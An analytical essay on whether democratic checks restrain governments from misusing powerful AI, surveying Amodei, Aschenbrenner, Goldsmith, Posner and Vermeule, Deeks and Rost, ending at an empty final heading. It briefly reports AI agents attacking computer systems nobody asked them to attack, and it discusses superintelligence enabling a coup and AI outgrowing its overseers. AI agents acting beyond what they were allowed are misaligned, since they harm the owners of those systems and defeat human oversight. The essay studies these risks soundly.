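# Do democratic institutions restrain governments from destructive uses of powerful AI?

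## What counts as restraint, and how it could be tested

Democratic governments have to answer to others for how they use their armies, police forces and intelligence agencies. Voters can remove a leader, legislators can refuse money, judges can declare an act unlawful, and journalists can publish what officials want to keep secret. Many people who want democracies to lead in artificial intelligence (AI) expect these checks to stop a democratic government from using it for aggression abroad or repression at home. Others expect the checks to fail. Much of the disagreement is about how governments have behaved, but the two sides also often mean different things by "democracy", "restraint" and "better".

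### Democracies, powerful AI and destructive use

Powerful AI means systems that match or exceed human experts in most fields and that their owner can run in very large numbers. The number of systems matters as much as their skill, because police forces have long been able to read a suspect's letters but lacked the staff to read everyone's.

A liberal democracy is a state with free competitive elections, protected civil liberties, and courts and a legislature that can overrule the executive. The executive is the president or prime minister together with the armed forces, police and intelligence agencies under them. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) measures elections and checks on the executive separately. It comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that turns the judgements of some 4,200 scholars and country experts into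 scores from 0 to 1. In V-Dem's scheme, an electoral democracy has free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage and reasonably equal conditions for parties and the press. A liberal democracy also has a legislature and judiciary that effectively check the executive, and a rule of law that secures equal civil liberties.

A country can therefore keep its elections while losing its checks. V-Dem's liberal democracy score for the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and by its classification the country was no longer a liberal democracy, for the first time in over fifty years. The score for legislative constraints on the executive fell most, from 0.86 to 0.61 in a single year. The score for judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84, and the scores for elections barely changed, partly because V-Dem reassesses them only in election years. In a commentary in the same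 volume, four of the project's five principal investigators rightly object that the lines between its categories are arbitrary and that countries on either side of a line may be much alike. But the drop in the legislative score does not depend on those lines, and it is a reason to treat liberal democracy as a matter of degree and to examine each check separately.

Destructive use means a government's use of AI for any of four purposes:

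- open war, meaning aggression against another state or the killing of civilians in a campaign the world can see
- secret operations abroad, such as sabotage or the subversion of another government, which the government responsible plans so that it can deny them
- surveillance and repression at home
- seizure of power, in which a leader uses AI to escape the checks altogether, for instance by staying in office after losing an election

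The list excludes defence against an attack, although governments that attack usually claim to be defending themselves. The purposes on the list differ in ways that affect how well institutions can check them. Everyone learns of a war when it starts, but covert action and surveillance can run for years before anyone outside the executive hears of them, and the people under surveillance may never find out. A successful seizure of power removes whoever would have punished it.

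A check restrains a government when the government does less harm than it would have done without the check. The government may never begin, stop partway or choose a smaller operation, and it may do so because it saw its predecessor go to prison. A government with no wish to bomb its neighbour shows no restraint by leaving it alone.

### The checks and what each one needs

A check is any person or body that can discover, block, delay or punish an act of the executive. Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova (2020), in *Constraining Governments*, sort most checks by their position relative to the government: voters and parties below it; courts, legislatures and oversight agencies beside it; and the press and civil society outside it. They also distinguish answerability (the government has to explain itself) from enforcement (it suffers a penalty). Journalists can help make a government explain itself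 but cannot penalize it. The scheme omits officials and soldiers who refuse orders, but any list of checks on the use of force has to include them.

| Check | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Voters remove a leader, and leaders who expect this avoid acts that voters would punish | Voters who know of the act and care about it; a vote that comes soon enough; a loser who leaves |
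| Legislature | Members forbid acts by law, refuse money and question officials | Access to secrets; a majority willing to oppose the executive; an executive that spends only as the law allows |
| Courts | Judges declare an act unlawful and order officials to stop | A person with standing to sue; evidence; time for a hearing; officials who obey |
| Inspectors and oversight boards | Auditors inside the state read secret files and report what they find | Access to the files; protection from dismissal; someone with power who acts on the report |
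| Press | Reporters publish what the government hides, which sets the other checks in motion | Sources; freedom to publish; readers or institutions able to impose a penalty |
| Refusal | Officials and soldiers withhold the work that an order requires | An operation that cannot run without them; an understanding of what the order is for; too many refusers to replace |

Nearly every row of the table involves knowledge of what the government is doing. The Church Committee, a US Senate committee that investigated the country's intelligence agencies, reported in 1976 that those responsible for overseeing domestic intelligence had often been unaware of the details of its abuses. It also blamed them for a "reluctance to know". In 1972 the Attorney General, formally in charge of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), said he did not know whether the bureau had guidelines for domestic intelligence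 investigations. The committee found that many illegal or abusive operations ended only after Congress or the press had exposed them or threatened to. This finding supports both sides of the argument, because exposure worked but the operations continued until it came.

One weakness of elections as a restraint is that they happen only periodically. O'Donnell (1998), a political scientist writing about new democracies with unsettled parties, made this point and added that it is unclear how well elections hold officials to account. According to research by Håvard Hegre, Michael Bernhard and Jan Teorell, summarised in Walsh's *Political Accountability* (2020), legislatures, courts and civil society do more than elections to prevent armed conflict because they operate continuously. But a lawsuit still takes months. If an operation is over within a day, only a law passed beforehand, a leader's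 fear of later punishment, or a refusal to take part can affect it.

A court can review a government act only if someone has standing, the right to bring a case. *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) concerned Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a provision enacted in 2008 that allowed the government to collect foreigners' communications without individual court orders. The challengers said they were already paying to protect their international communications from it. The U.S. Supreme Court held, 5–4, that they lacked standing because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and they could not show that theirs was. People under secret surveillance can rarely show this. The majority answered that its holding "by no means insulates" Section 702 from judicial review, and that even if no one else could challenge the law, that would not be a reason to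 find standing.

A check can fail for lack of enforcement even when the public knows what the government is doing. O'Donnell warned that without state agencies able to investigate and impose sanctions, press coverage and public anger may produce no more than general disaffection with the government. Nord and colleagues describe something close to this in the United States in 2025, involving actions that were all publicly known. The president dismissed inspectors general, the auditors inside government departments, at 17 or more agencies. The administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had assigned, and it refused to follow some court orders.

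*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats control in general as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which fails if any one of these functions fails. A check on government similarly needs knowledge of the act, a right to object and power to enforce. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each is present 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The check then works about 34 per cent of the time. With six such checks, all independent, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one works, which is roughly the intuition behind confidence in democratic institutions. But if all six rely on the same knowledge, an act hidden from one is hidden from all. The chance then drops to 69 per cent, and adding more checks can never raise it above 70. Much of the dispute over democratic restraint is about how likely the checks are to fail together.

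### Three questions that need separate answers

People who ask whether democracies can be trusted with powerful AI may want to know whether democracies behave better than autocracies, or whether they meet the standards set in their own constitutions, laws and treaties. Or they may want to know whether any good behaviour comes from elections, courts and legislatures rather than from wealth, alliances or fear of retaliation.

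Whether a government counts as restrained can depend on whether it is compared with autocracies or judged against its own law. A government that illegally wiretaps a few thousand of its citizens does better than one that jails dissidents by the hundred thousand, but it still breaks its own law. Someone deciding which countries should be ahead in AI mostly needs the comparison with autocracies. That comparison is of little help in deciding how much a democratic government may do with AI before new limits are in place, where its record of following its own law matters far more.

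The cause matters most for prediction. If fear of retaliation has kept democracies peaceful, then a lead in AI large enough to remove that fear would end the peace too, regardless of the constitution. If courts and legislatures have kept the peace, it should last as long as they do. Nobody can assign forms of government to countries at random, so researchers ask instead how strong a rival explanation would need to be. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, Imai and Lo (2021) calculate that a hidden factor would have to be 47 times more prevalent in pairs of democracies than in other pairs to explain away the link between democracy and peace. They grant that no one can rule out such a factor without experiments. Their figure is impressive, but it covers only conflict between two democracies, not wiretaps, coups or attacks on states that are not democracies.

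Researchers could also study each check separately. As Lührmann and colleagues note, institutions that constrain a government can exist in states that are not democratic, and the strength of those institutions varies a good deal. A researcher can therefore ask whether governments facing stronger courts or legislatures behave better than equally rich and well-allied governments facing weaker ones. This is closer to the question about AI than comparing "democracies" with "autocracies", because the fear is of a democracy whose checks have weakened.

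### Why restraint leaves so little evidence

A president who drops a plan because a lawyer warns that Congress would find out has been restrained, but the decision may leave no trace. Political scientists who study international crises face the same difficulty in measuring audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home, at worst the loss of office, when they make a public threat and then back down. *Looking for Audience Costs* (Schultz 2001) used a formal model and simulations to show that counting how many leaders lost office this way is a poor test of whether democratic leaders suffer more. Leaders with a lot to lose take care to avoid backing down from a public threat, so the recorded cases come mainly from leaders with little to lose. The count therefore understates both the average audience cost and the difference between democracies and other regimes.

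Another invented example shows how severe this problem can be. Half of all democratic leaders face an 80 per cent chance of losing office if they back down, while the other half, and every autocrat, face a 10 per cent chance. No leader accepts a risk above 20 per cent. The true average risk is 45 per cent for democratic leaders and 10 per cent for autocrats. But only the democratic leaders facing a 10 per cent risk ever back down, so the observed rate of losing office after backing down is 10 per cent for both groups.

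*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) notes that some researchers call these costs the "dark matter" of political science, and tries to measure them indirectly. It treats the cost as an unknown number for each country, in a model where states repeatedly choose whether to start a dispute, back down, stand firm or escalate. Each value of the cost implies a different mix of outcomes, so a country's actual mix can be used to estimate its cost, though the estimate can be no better than the model.

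A sceptic could fairly object that this makes the hopeful view impossible to refute, since every abuse that did not happen can count as one deterred. Schultz's argument explains why a blank record is weak evidence against restraint, but it gives no reason to treat that record as evidence for restraint.

Undiscovered abuses are also missing from the record. The Church Committee's report covers only abuses that came to light, and leaders have reasons to act in secret. *Going Private* (Baum 2004) found that US presidents often handle foreign crises out of public view, particularly when the stakes are modest. Autocracies presumably hide more, because no committee ever opens their files. A count of known abuses will therefore tend to make democracies look worse than they are when compared with autocracies, while also making them appear to follow their own laws more closely than they do.

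The most useful evidence comes from cases where a check appeared or vanished at a known date, or where an archive preserves a plan that officials approved and then abandoned. Even these cases need careful reading, because a government may drop a plan but keep part of it. In 1970, during the protests against the Vietnam War, the US intelligence agencies drew up the Huston Plan, which would have loosened controls on surveillance techniques and coordinated the collection of intelligence on dissent at home. The president approved it and quickly withdrew his approval. But Tom Charles Huston, for whom the plan is named, testified that the part the president valued most was a body to coordinate the work. The Church Committee found that two months later the Justice Department had an Intelligence Evaluation Committee that compiled and evaluated domestic intelligence.

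Nearly all the cases with a documented outcome involve older technologies such as bombs, biological weapons, wiretaps and drones. AI systems anywhere near the definition of powerful AI are very new, governments keep much of their military and intelligence use secret, and full investigations tend to come late. In the 1970s, the Church Committee was still uncovering practices that dated from before the Second World War. Older cases are a fair guide to checks that work the same way whatever the technology, such as a legislature's vote on whether to go to war, but a poor guide to checks that depended on how many people an operation needed. AI tools need so few people that governments might get around those safeguards, a danger that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, raises in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

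Most of the cases are also American. The United States has very large armed forces and intelligence agencies, and it has published an unusual amount about their misdeeds through congressional inquiries, court rulings and released archives. It also leads in AI, so evidence about its government is useful in itself. That evidence may not apply to parliamentary systems, where legislators can remove a prime minister between elections by a simple vote. It also may not apply to the United States today. Nord and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 the legislature constrained the American executive less than at any time in more than a century, and far less than when the Senate opened the FBI's files.

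## The case that democracies will use powerful AI with restraint

Dario Amodei has made the fullest case that democracies will use powerful AI with restraint, in a series of essays since October 2024. He first wrote about the danger that an autocracy would take the lead in AI, and only later wrote at length about what democracies might do if they led. By June 2026 his hope depended heavily on laws that had not yet passed.

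### A coalition with the upper hand

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei expected AI to improve health almost everywhere but saw no strong reason to expect it to advance democracy or peace. He worried that better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats, and concluded that democracies needed to be ahead when powerful AI arrived. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Eventually, even the coalition's worst adversaries would do better by accepting this offer than by competing.

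The best outcome he imagined was an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had at the end of the Cold War. He also suggested that AI could monitor courts and police for violations of basic rights. This supports the hopeful view because AI could then strengthen the checks on the executive as well as the executive itself. But he called such ideas vague and perhaps unrealistically utopian, and he said little about what would stop the coalition's members from abusing their superiority. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, wrote that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, used the same name for it, and that it was gaining support in American and allied security circles.

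### An immune system that can turn on the body

Fifteen months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranked democracies that are competitive in AI second among the actors he most feared would use AI to seize or entrench power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first because it combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Other non-democratic countries with large data centres and AI companies ranked below democracies. He wrote that the world needs democracies to fight autocracies, but that, like an immune system, they might turn on the people they protect. He added that some safeguards against this were already eroding in some democracies.

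He wanted to arm democracies anyway, because he thought only comparably powerful AI could defend against powerful AI. Each generation of systems helps to build the next, so the leading country might extend its lead, and he was not confident that nuclear weapons would still deter it. He said democracies should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He entirely ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He found it harder to draw a line for fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, since both have legitimate uses in defence. He asked for great caution and guardrails for these, mainly because he feared that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

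He did not think existing law would enforce even the clearest of these limits. The US government could probably record every conversation held in public, such as on street corners, without violating the Constitution. Nobody could have sorted through so many recordings before, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He therefore supported new civil liberties legislation, perhaps even a constitutional amendment, and said that the most powerful systems might need oversight from outside the executive branch. In the same essay he wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away, but an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and the United States last ratified one in 1992.

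The limits he proposed also protect a democracy's own people much better than they protect foreigners. He suggested that some offensive uses of autonomous weapons should count as crimes against humanity, but he also wanted democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which is hard to imagine without covert action. If secretly subverting other governments is a destructive use of AI, then the leading advocate of the hopeful view partly endorses such a use.

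### The essays of June and September 2026

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) turned the January lines into legal proposals. A court or legal review panel might hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, or developers might train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight, or both. The law would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police. It would also close a gap that lets agencies buy data about Americans from private companies and analyse it in bulk. Anyone facing prosecutors or regulators would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

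The off switch is the most interesting of these, because a court that could disable a weapon would not have to rely on officials to obey its orders. The switch's value would depend on who built it and who could disconnect it, probably the executive or its contractors.

Amodei now also proposed that countries must reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like these to join the coalition. But each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and he did not explain who would hold the United States, the strongest member, to this condition.

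In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei changed his position on speed and called on companies to slow the improvement of their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace, and that democratic governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. None of these steps restricts what a democratic government may do with the AI it has. The principles for legislation in his sequel later that year, as listed in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), also concern how companies develop AI. The June essay is still his most detailed account of limits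 on the state.

Amodei's view of who should lead did not change. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the September essay's warning that a Chinese lead would put projects linked to the Communist Party "in a position to militarily dominate democracies". On this argument, democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quotes Amodei as saying his proposed restrictions on China could significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

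The new laws Amodei asks for may be slow to come. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills, and that the White House preferred a voluntary accord with the companies. Neither the bills nor the accord included the limits on government that he wants, which might meet more resistance because the executive would have to accept restrictions on itself.

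Amodei also runs a company that sells AI to governments. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported in January 2026 that critics accused Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, and that others pointed to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Keeping chips from Chinese laboratories would hold back Anthropic's rivals, and arming democracies with AI would bring it customers. This self-interest is a good reason to check his claims about China and the value of a lead against other evidence. It is a weaker explanation for the limits he proposes on government, because Anthropic's insistence on some of them led to a damaging dispute with the Pentagon.

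### Aschenbrenner's less hedged version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case with fewer reservations in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thought it plausible that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher. Such systems would speed up research so much that AI far beyond human ability would soon follow. A lead of a few years, perhaps only months, could then decide a war. A dictator with such AI might rule permanently, since machines would do the policing and no soldiers would be left to mutiny. Aschenbrenner wanted the free world to win by a comfortable margin, so that it could use some of its lead to work on safety. Amodei's September essay treats the American lead in much the same way.

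Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take over the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028, in something like the Manhattan Project, and he thought it should. He argued that a company's chief executive who controlled superhuman AI would answer to almost nobody, whereas the government has a tested chain of command and constitutional checks that have lasted more than two centuries, through several technological revolutions. He gave much less space than Amodei to the possibility that the government would abuse the technology.

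The long record is some evidence that democracies will use powerful AI with restraint. But every president in it needed large numbers of people to fight, spy and keep order, and Aschenbrenner himself explains, in his account of dictatorship, why that need might end.

### Goldsmith and the watched presidency

In *Power and Constraint* (2012), Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith examines how American institutions have restrained a president in wartime, a subject that neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner covers in much detail. In 2003 and 2004, Goldsmith headed the Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the executive branch what the law allows, and withdrew legal opinions that had approved harsh interrogation of prisoners.

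Goldsmith argued that Barack Obama kept so many of George W. Bush's counterterrorism policies, after campaigning against them, because other institutions had already changed those policies a good deal by 2009. Reporters had revealed secret prisons run by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and the agency's own inspector general had investigated interrogations. Human rights groups had sued for documents and on behalf of prisoners. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled against the military tribunals that Bush had created on his own authority, and Congress then passed a law to govern new ones. In 2008 the court allowed prisoners at Guantánamo Bay to challenge their detention before federal judges.

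Goldsmith concluded that the presidency had become more powerful than ever but also more accountable than ever. Many of the checks on it dated from the reforms that followed the scandals of the 1970s, including those the Church Committee investigated. This history is probably the best institutional argument for the hopeful view, because a democracy discovered abuses, built new checks and used them a generation later in a different kind of emergency. Amodei is asking for the same thing to happen again, but much faster.

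The checks in Goldsmith's account were often late. The first prisoners reached Guantánamo in January 2002, more than six years before the 2008 ruling. The CIA's inspector general finished the report on interrogations in 2004, the year after the agency last used waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning. Goldsmith also accepted that the process left the president with much of the disputed power, on firmer legal ground. He saw this as a strength because the policies that survived had been scrutinized. A critic who compares those policies with the law before 2001 could reasonably see it as a loss. Some of the officials who monitor the executive have also become easier to remove since he wrote, as the dismissals of inspectors general in 2025 showed.

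### The argument as premises

Put together, these writers offer an argument with seven premises. No one of them states it in exactly this form.

1. A country well ahead in powerful AI will be able to dominate countries that are behind. *A forecast, which earlier military technologies can inform but not settle.*
2. If democracies do not lead, an autocracy with fewer checks on its government will. *Partly factual: researchers can compare both the AI systems and the checks.*
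3. Governments under stronger checks have used their power less destructively, abroad as well as at home. *Factual, and testable against the historical record.*
4. The checks work even on secret operations and during emergencies. *Factual, and testable in the same way.*
5. They will still work once machines do much of the work of soldiers, police and analysts, or legislators will replace them in time. *A forecast, with partial evidence from drones, AI targeting and recent disputes over military AI.*
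6. The effort to gain and keep the lead will not itself weaken the checks or start a war. *Partly testable, from past arms races and emergencies.*
7. An autocracy with powerful AI would be so much worse that the risk of a democracy misusing it is worth taking. *A value judgement, though it depends on how large the factual differences are.*

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both conclude that democracies should seek the lead in powerful AI and accept limits on how they use it. Aschenbrenner relies mostly on existing checks for those limits, and Amodei mostly on new ones.

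The case rests largely on a comparison with autocracy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories competing at the frontier, so a choice about who leads is for now a choice between two governments. The paper also argues that autocracies have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI may remove this limit. If it does, democracies would be affected too, but they would still have elections, courts, legislatures and a press, whereas autocracies would lose one of the few checks they had. This argument is strong as long as those democratic institutions do not themselves depend on officials who object or leak.

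*2028* also argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months would make safety easier, because companies and governments in a close race feel pressure to skip precautions. Bauschard thinks a very large lead could be dangerous too, because Chinese leaders who believed that American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage might attack Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. He accepts that democracies need enough AI to deter aggression and defend themselves, but he finds the case for a general lead more asserted than demonstrated. A country that leads in AI models can still be behind in the factories, energy and engineers it needs to turn them into weapons.

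An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, challenges the comparison between democracies and autocracies. Autocracy describes how a state treats its own people, but outsiders have more reason to ask whether the state is aggressive. Amodei himself wrote that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. He would answer that a government able to dominate other countries might well do so, but that is equally a reason to look at how democracies have behaved abroad when they were much stronger than their opponents. The democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely or never fight wars against one another, does not directly reassure a country that is not a democracy. Its people could accept every factual premise on the list and still reject the conclusion, because they would bear much of the risk and have no vote in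 the country that leads in AI.

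## The case that the checks will fail

People who doubt democratic restraint agree on little else. Some think nobody outside the executive will understand what its AI is doing. Others think legislatures and courts give way in any emergency. Still others expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, to make its owner stronger than the state. Realists, who explain how states behave by the balance of power between them, think constitutions never had much to do with peace. Evidence against one of these views may not weaken the others. For example, the history of wiretapping can show how well officials hide things, but not whether an AI could defeat an army.

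### Secrecy: decisions hidden twice

A government's gravest decisions, about war and spying, are the ones the public sees least. Deeks (2025) argues in *The Double Black Box* that AI makes this problem worse. Classification already hides what the executive does. If the executive relies on AI whose reasoning its own operators cannot fully explain, an overseer who sees the classified information may still not learn why the government acted as it did.

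Patel (2025) reviews Deeks's book in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* and describes the problems each overseer faces. Government lawyers have to judge whether an operation is legal, but they will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, particularly if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not learn how much autonomy a weapon had when it failed, or that an AI tool helped to write an important intelligence report. They may not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks adds that Congress may have little interest in investigating, since both parties see AI as the key to competition with China. The Church Committee found a similar reluctance in the 1970s, when AI was not a factor.

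Software may not be harder to oversee than people. An inspector with full access to a targeting program could run it thousands of times, changing one fact each time to see whether the decision changes. Nobody can do that with an official, whose motives are also opaque. This suggests that traditional government secrecy is the main obstacle to oversight, because it keeps out the people who could run such tests.

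Secrecy can block access even when it is only commercial. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. The developer kept the program's workings secret as a trade secret, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges continue using it in sentencing as long as they received written warnings about its limits.

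Deeks wants Congress to require reports on high-risk AI, modelled on those it already receives about covert action, and to forbid AI in nuclear command and control. She also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI. Patel doubts that the covert-action reporting rules would transfer easily to AI, because they cover separate acts that can be listed. A system that supports battlefield commanders may run continuously, and Congress would have to decide which outputs it wanted reported.

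Deeks observes that only the executive has so far set substantive rules for its own national security AI. The best known of these rules is Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Patel points out that the directive does not define "appropriate" or specify who should define it.

Patel also gives some reason for optimism. Congress has required the executive to review important opinions of the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for release, and the published versions, though partly blacked out, have let outsiders judge whether some surveillance programmes were lawful. A determined legislature can evidently lift at least some of the secrecy around national security. Deeks also records two cases in which public objections changed an agency's plans for AI.

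### Urgency: checks that arrive late

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, think the problem is how legislatures and courts work, and that full information would not solve it. Their *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009) compares the American responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. They borrow the claim that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a crisis from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party. Before a crisis, legislators have too little information to prepare and nothing to gain politically by trying. Once it has begun, they are too numerous and too slow to manage it.

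The executive therefore acts first, often by stretching old laws. After the 2001 attacks, the Bush administration targeted al-Qaeda's money partly under a 1977 statute that Congress had passed to restrict the president's power to seize property in a crisis. In 2008, officials in effect bought the insurer AIG under a 1932 law that allowed loans. Congress then granted broad new powers, though not all that the administration had asked for.

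The courts said almost nothing about counterterrorism until 2004. Posner and Vermeule note that the Supreme Court's rulings of 2006 and 2008, which Goldsmith treats as evidence that the checks worked, did not order anyone's release and led only to more legal process. Posner (2013) says in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11* that the courts gave the executive "a nearly free pass" for at least the first five to seven years.

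Posner and Vermeule also disagree with Goldsmith about the value of the 1970s reforms. They think most of those laws have constrained presidents very little in a crisis, because public anger cooled and Congress lost the will to enforce them. If they are right, new limits on government AI could pass after a scandal and still be useless ten years later.

Posner describes Stephen Holmes's argument that rules help most in emergencies. Holmes watched two nurses read a patient's blood type aloud to each other, swap the bag and the chart, and read it again before an urgent transfusion. The routine took time but prevented a common and deadly mistake. Posner replies that rules suit events that recur, while the emergencies that call for deference are new. Both could be right about AI. The first crisis involving powerful AI will be unlike earlier ones, but a military that uses AI to choose targets will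 face the same decision every day, and a fixed procedure for checking targets could survive a crisis that nobody foresaw.

Posner and Vermeule think presidents still face political limits. They argue that the Bush administration showed Congress more respect in 2008 because the administration had lost popularity and credibility. Vermeule compares the modern president to the Tudor monarchs, who faced weak legal checks but had good reason to fear a backlash. In *Tyrannophobia*, Posner and Vermeule (2009) call the fear of dictatorship irrational because the United States has never had a dictatorship or come close.

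However, public opinion is a lopsided check on secret uses of AI. Posner argues that the executive can hide what goes into counterterrorism policy but not the result, which is whether terrorists kill civilians. Voters notice a bombing that surveillance failed to prevent but not a secret file on somebody who did nothing wrong, so they can punish a president for too little surveillance much more easily than for too much. If Deeks is also right about secrecy, public opinion, the one constraint that Posner and Vermeule trust, would be weakest against the abuses people most fear from AI.

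Huq (2012) replies in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* that law and politics work together and that Posner and Vermeule underrate the law. In September 2008, with banks failing, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee to ask House Speaker Nancy Pelosi for legislation. Congress later used conditions on spending bills to stop President Obama from emptying the prison at Guantánamo Bay. A review in Law & Liberty adds that presidents asked Congress to approve each of the three major wars the country had fought since the Cold War. Smaller attacks fit Posner and Vermeule's account better. Congress held no vote before the bombing of Iran in June 2025, for example.

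Huq's examples are good evidence against the claim that law hardly matters. But Paulson and Obama both needed money that only Congress could provide. An executive that already had AI systems and the computers to run them might need much less from Congress, especially if the systems replaced people whose salaries Congress votes on each year.

The crises Posner and Vermeule studied also ended, and the Supreme Court grew bolder as the sense of threat faded. But a race with China over AI has no obvious end. Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?* describes how companies selling military AI make a vote against the technology look like a vote for authoritarianism. The article also points out that democratic decisions and proper testing are slow by design. If the race counts as the emergency, courts and legislatures could keep deferring to the executive for decades.

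### Overwhelming power: a court order with nobody to enforce it

A democracy survives partly because nobody inside it is strong enough to defy everyone else. Some argue that superintelligence would change this. Suppose a military research agency builds the first superintelligent AI and the official in charge decides to keep control of it. The president orders the army to seize the data centres, and the AI defeats the army. Congress passes a law requiring the agency to hand the system over, and the agency ignores it. After that, elections and courts continue only if the official allows them to.

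The AI in this scenario does exactly what its operator wants, and it matters little whether the country was a democracy beforehand. The argument allows two ways to avoid this outcome. Progress might be slow enough, and access wide enough, that no new generation of AI could overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or developers might build the AI to refuse orders that violate civil liberties. The law would then have to control how developers train the AI before anyone is powerful enough to evade the law. The AI would also have to resist later attempts to change its values, so a mistake in those values could be permanent.

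Much of the hopeful case rests on the same belief as the case for failure, that the first to build superintelligence will be able to neutralise its rivals' defences easily. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) survey predictions of this kind in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, drawing heavily on Aschenbrenner and Amodei. They add that a group with that much power would be "insulated from political checks and balances" at home, and that whoever controlled the system could carry out a "snap coup".

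An AI that could overcome China's armed forces could presumably overcome the marshals who enforce a court order. Anyone who wants democracies to win a decisive lead therefore needs some reason to think the advantage would work abroad but not at home. There may be one if control is divided among several companies and agencies, or if many people must cooperate to use the system, but Aschenbrenner's government project would concentrate control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* (2026) finds no settled balance even between the companies and the state, and warns that a laboratory with superintelligence could seize power.

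One reply is that the argument assumes an extreme kind of AI. A few million expert-level systems in a data centre would still depend on the surrounding country for electricity and staff. AI able to outproduce and outfight the whole United States would take years to arrive, and institutions could adapt in the meantime. Overwhelming force does not guarantee political control, as the United States learned in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. Nuclear weapons gave a few governments enormous destructive power without making them totalitarian. Dozens of organisations are building advanced AI, and people inside a group trying to seize power might leak or sabotage its plans.

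The reply is convincing against the claim that democracy would end by default as soon as someone built a superintelligence, but some parts of it are stronger than others. Governments with nuclear bombs still needed police and soldiers, because a bomb cannot patrol a street or read anyone's mail. Rival laboratories in California might help protect Americans from their own government, but those in China would do little. Objections from insiders can be expected to help only if the project still needs those people.

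AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* calls a lead large enough for world dominance unlikely for either country, partly because researchers have grown more sceptical that AI will rapidly improve itself. Amodei's report in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors weakens that reason, but it does not show that one country would keep the gains to itself.

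### Checks that fail together

Checks could fail long before anyone can defeat an army. Rost asks what would happen if a democracy gave a superintelligent system a limited role in government, with elected institutions able to overrule it. Existing expert bodies remain under control because their overseers can check them in several independent ways. Even if a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can question its governors and see whether inflation meets the target, and politicians can replace the governors when their terms end.

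All of this requires overseers who can tell whether the bank is doing its job. If they cannot follow an AI's reasoning or work out what caused its results, they cannot assess its explanations or know when to overrule it. Rost concludes that safeguards that used to fail separately would then fail together. He argues that this pattern applies to any AI system whose abilities grow faster than its overseers' tools for understanding it.

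This adds a second shared cause of failure to the invented example, in which six checks relied on the same knowledge and so could never work more than 70 per cent of the time. If overseers could also understand only half of what they discovered, the limit would fall to 35 per cent, however many committees and courts there were.

Rost's argument is strongest if the overseers have no comparable AI. A legislature with its own systems could use them to examine the executive's, much as Amodei proposes for people facing prosecutors. That would restore some independence, though less if both branches bought their systems from the same company and those systems missed the same problems.

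### Rivals: restraint from outside

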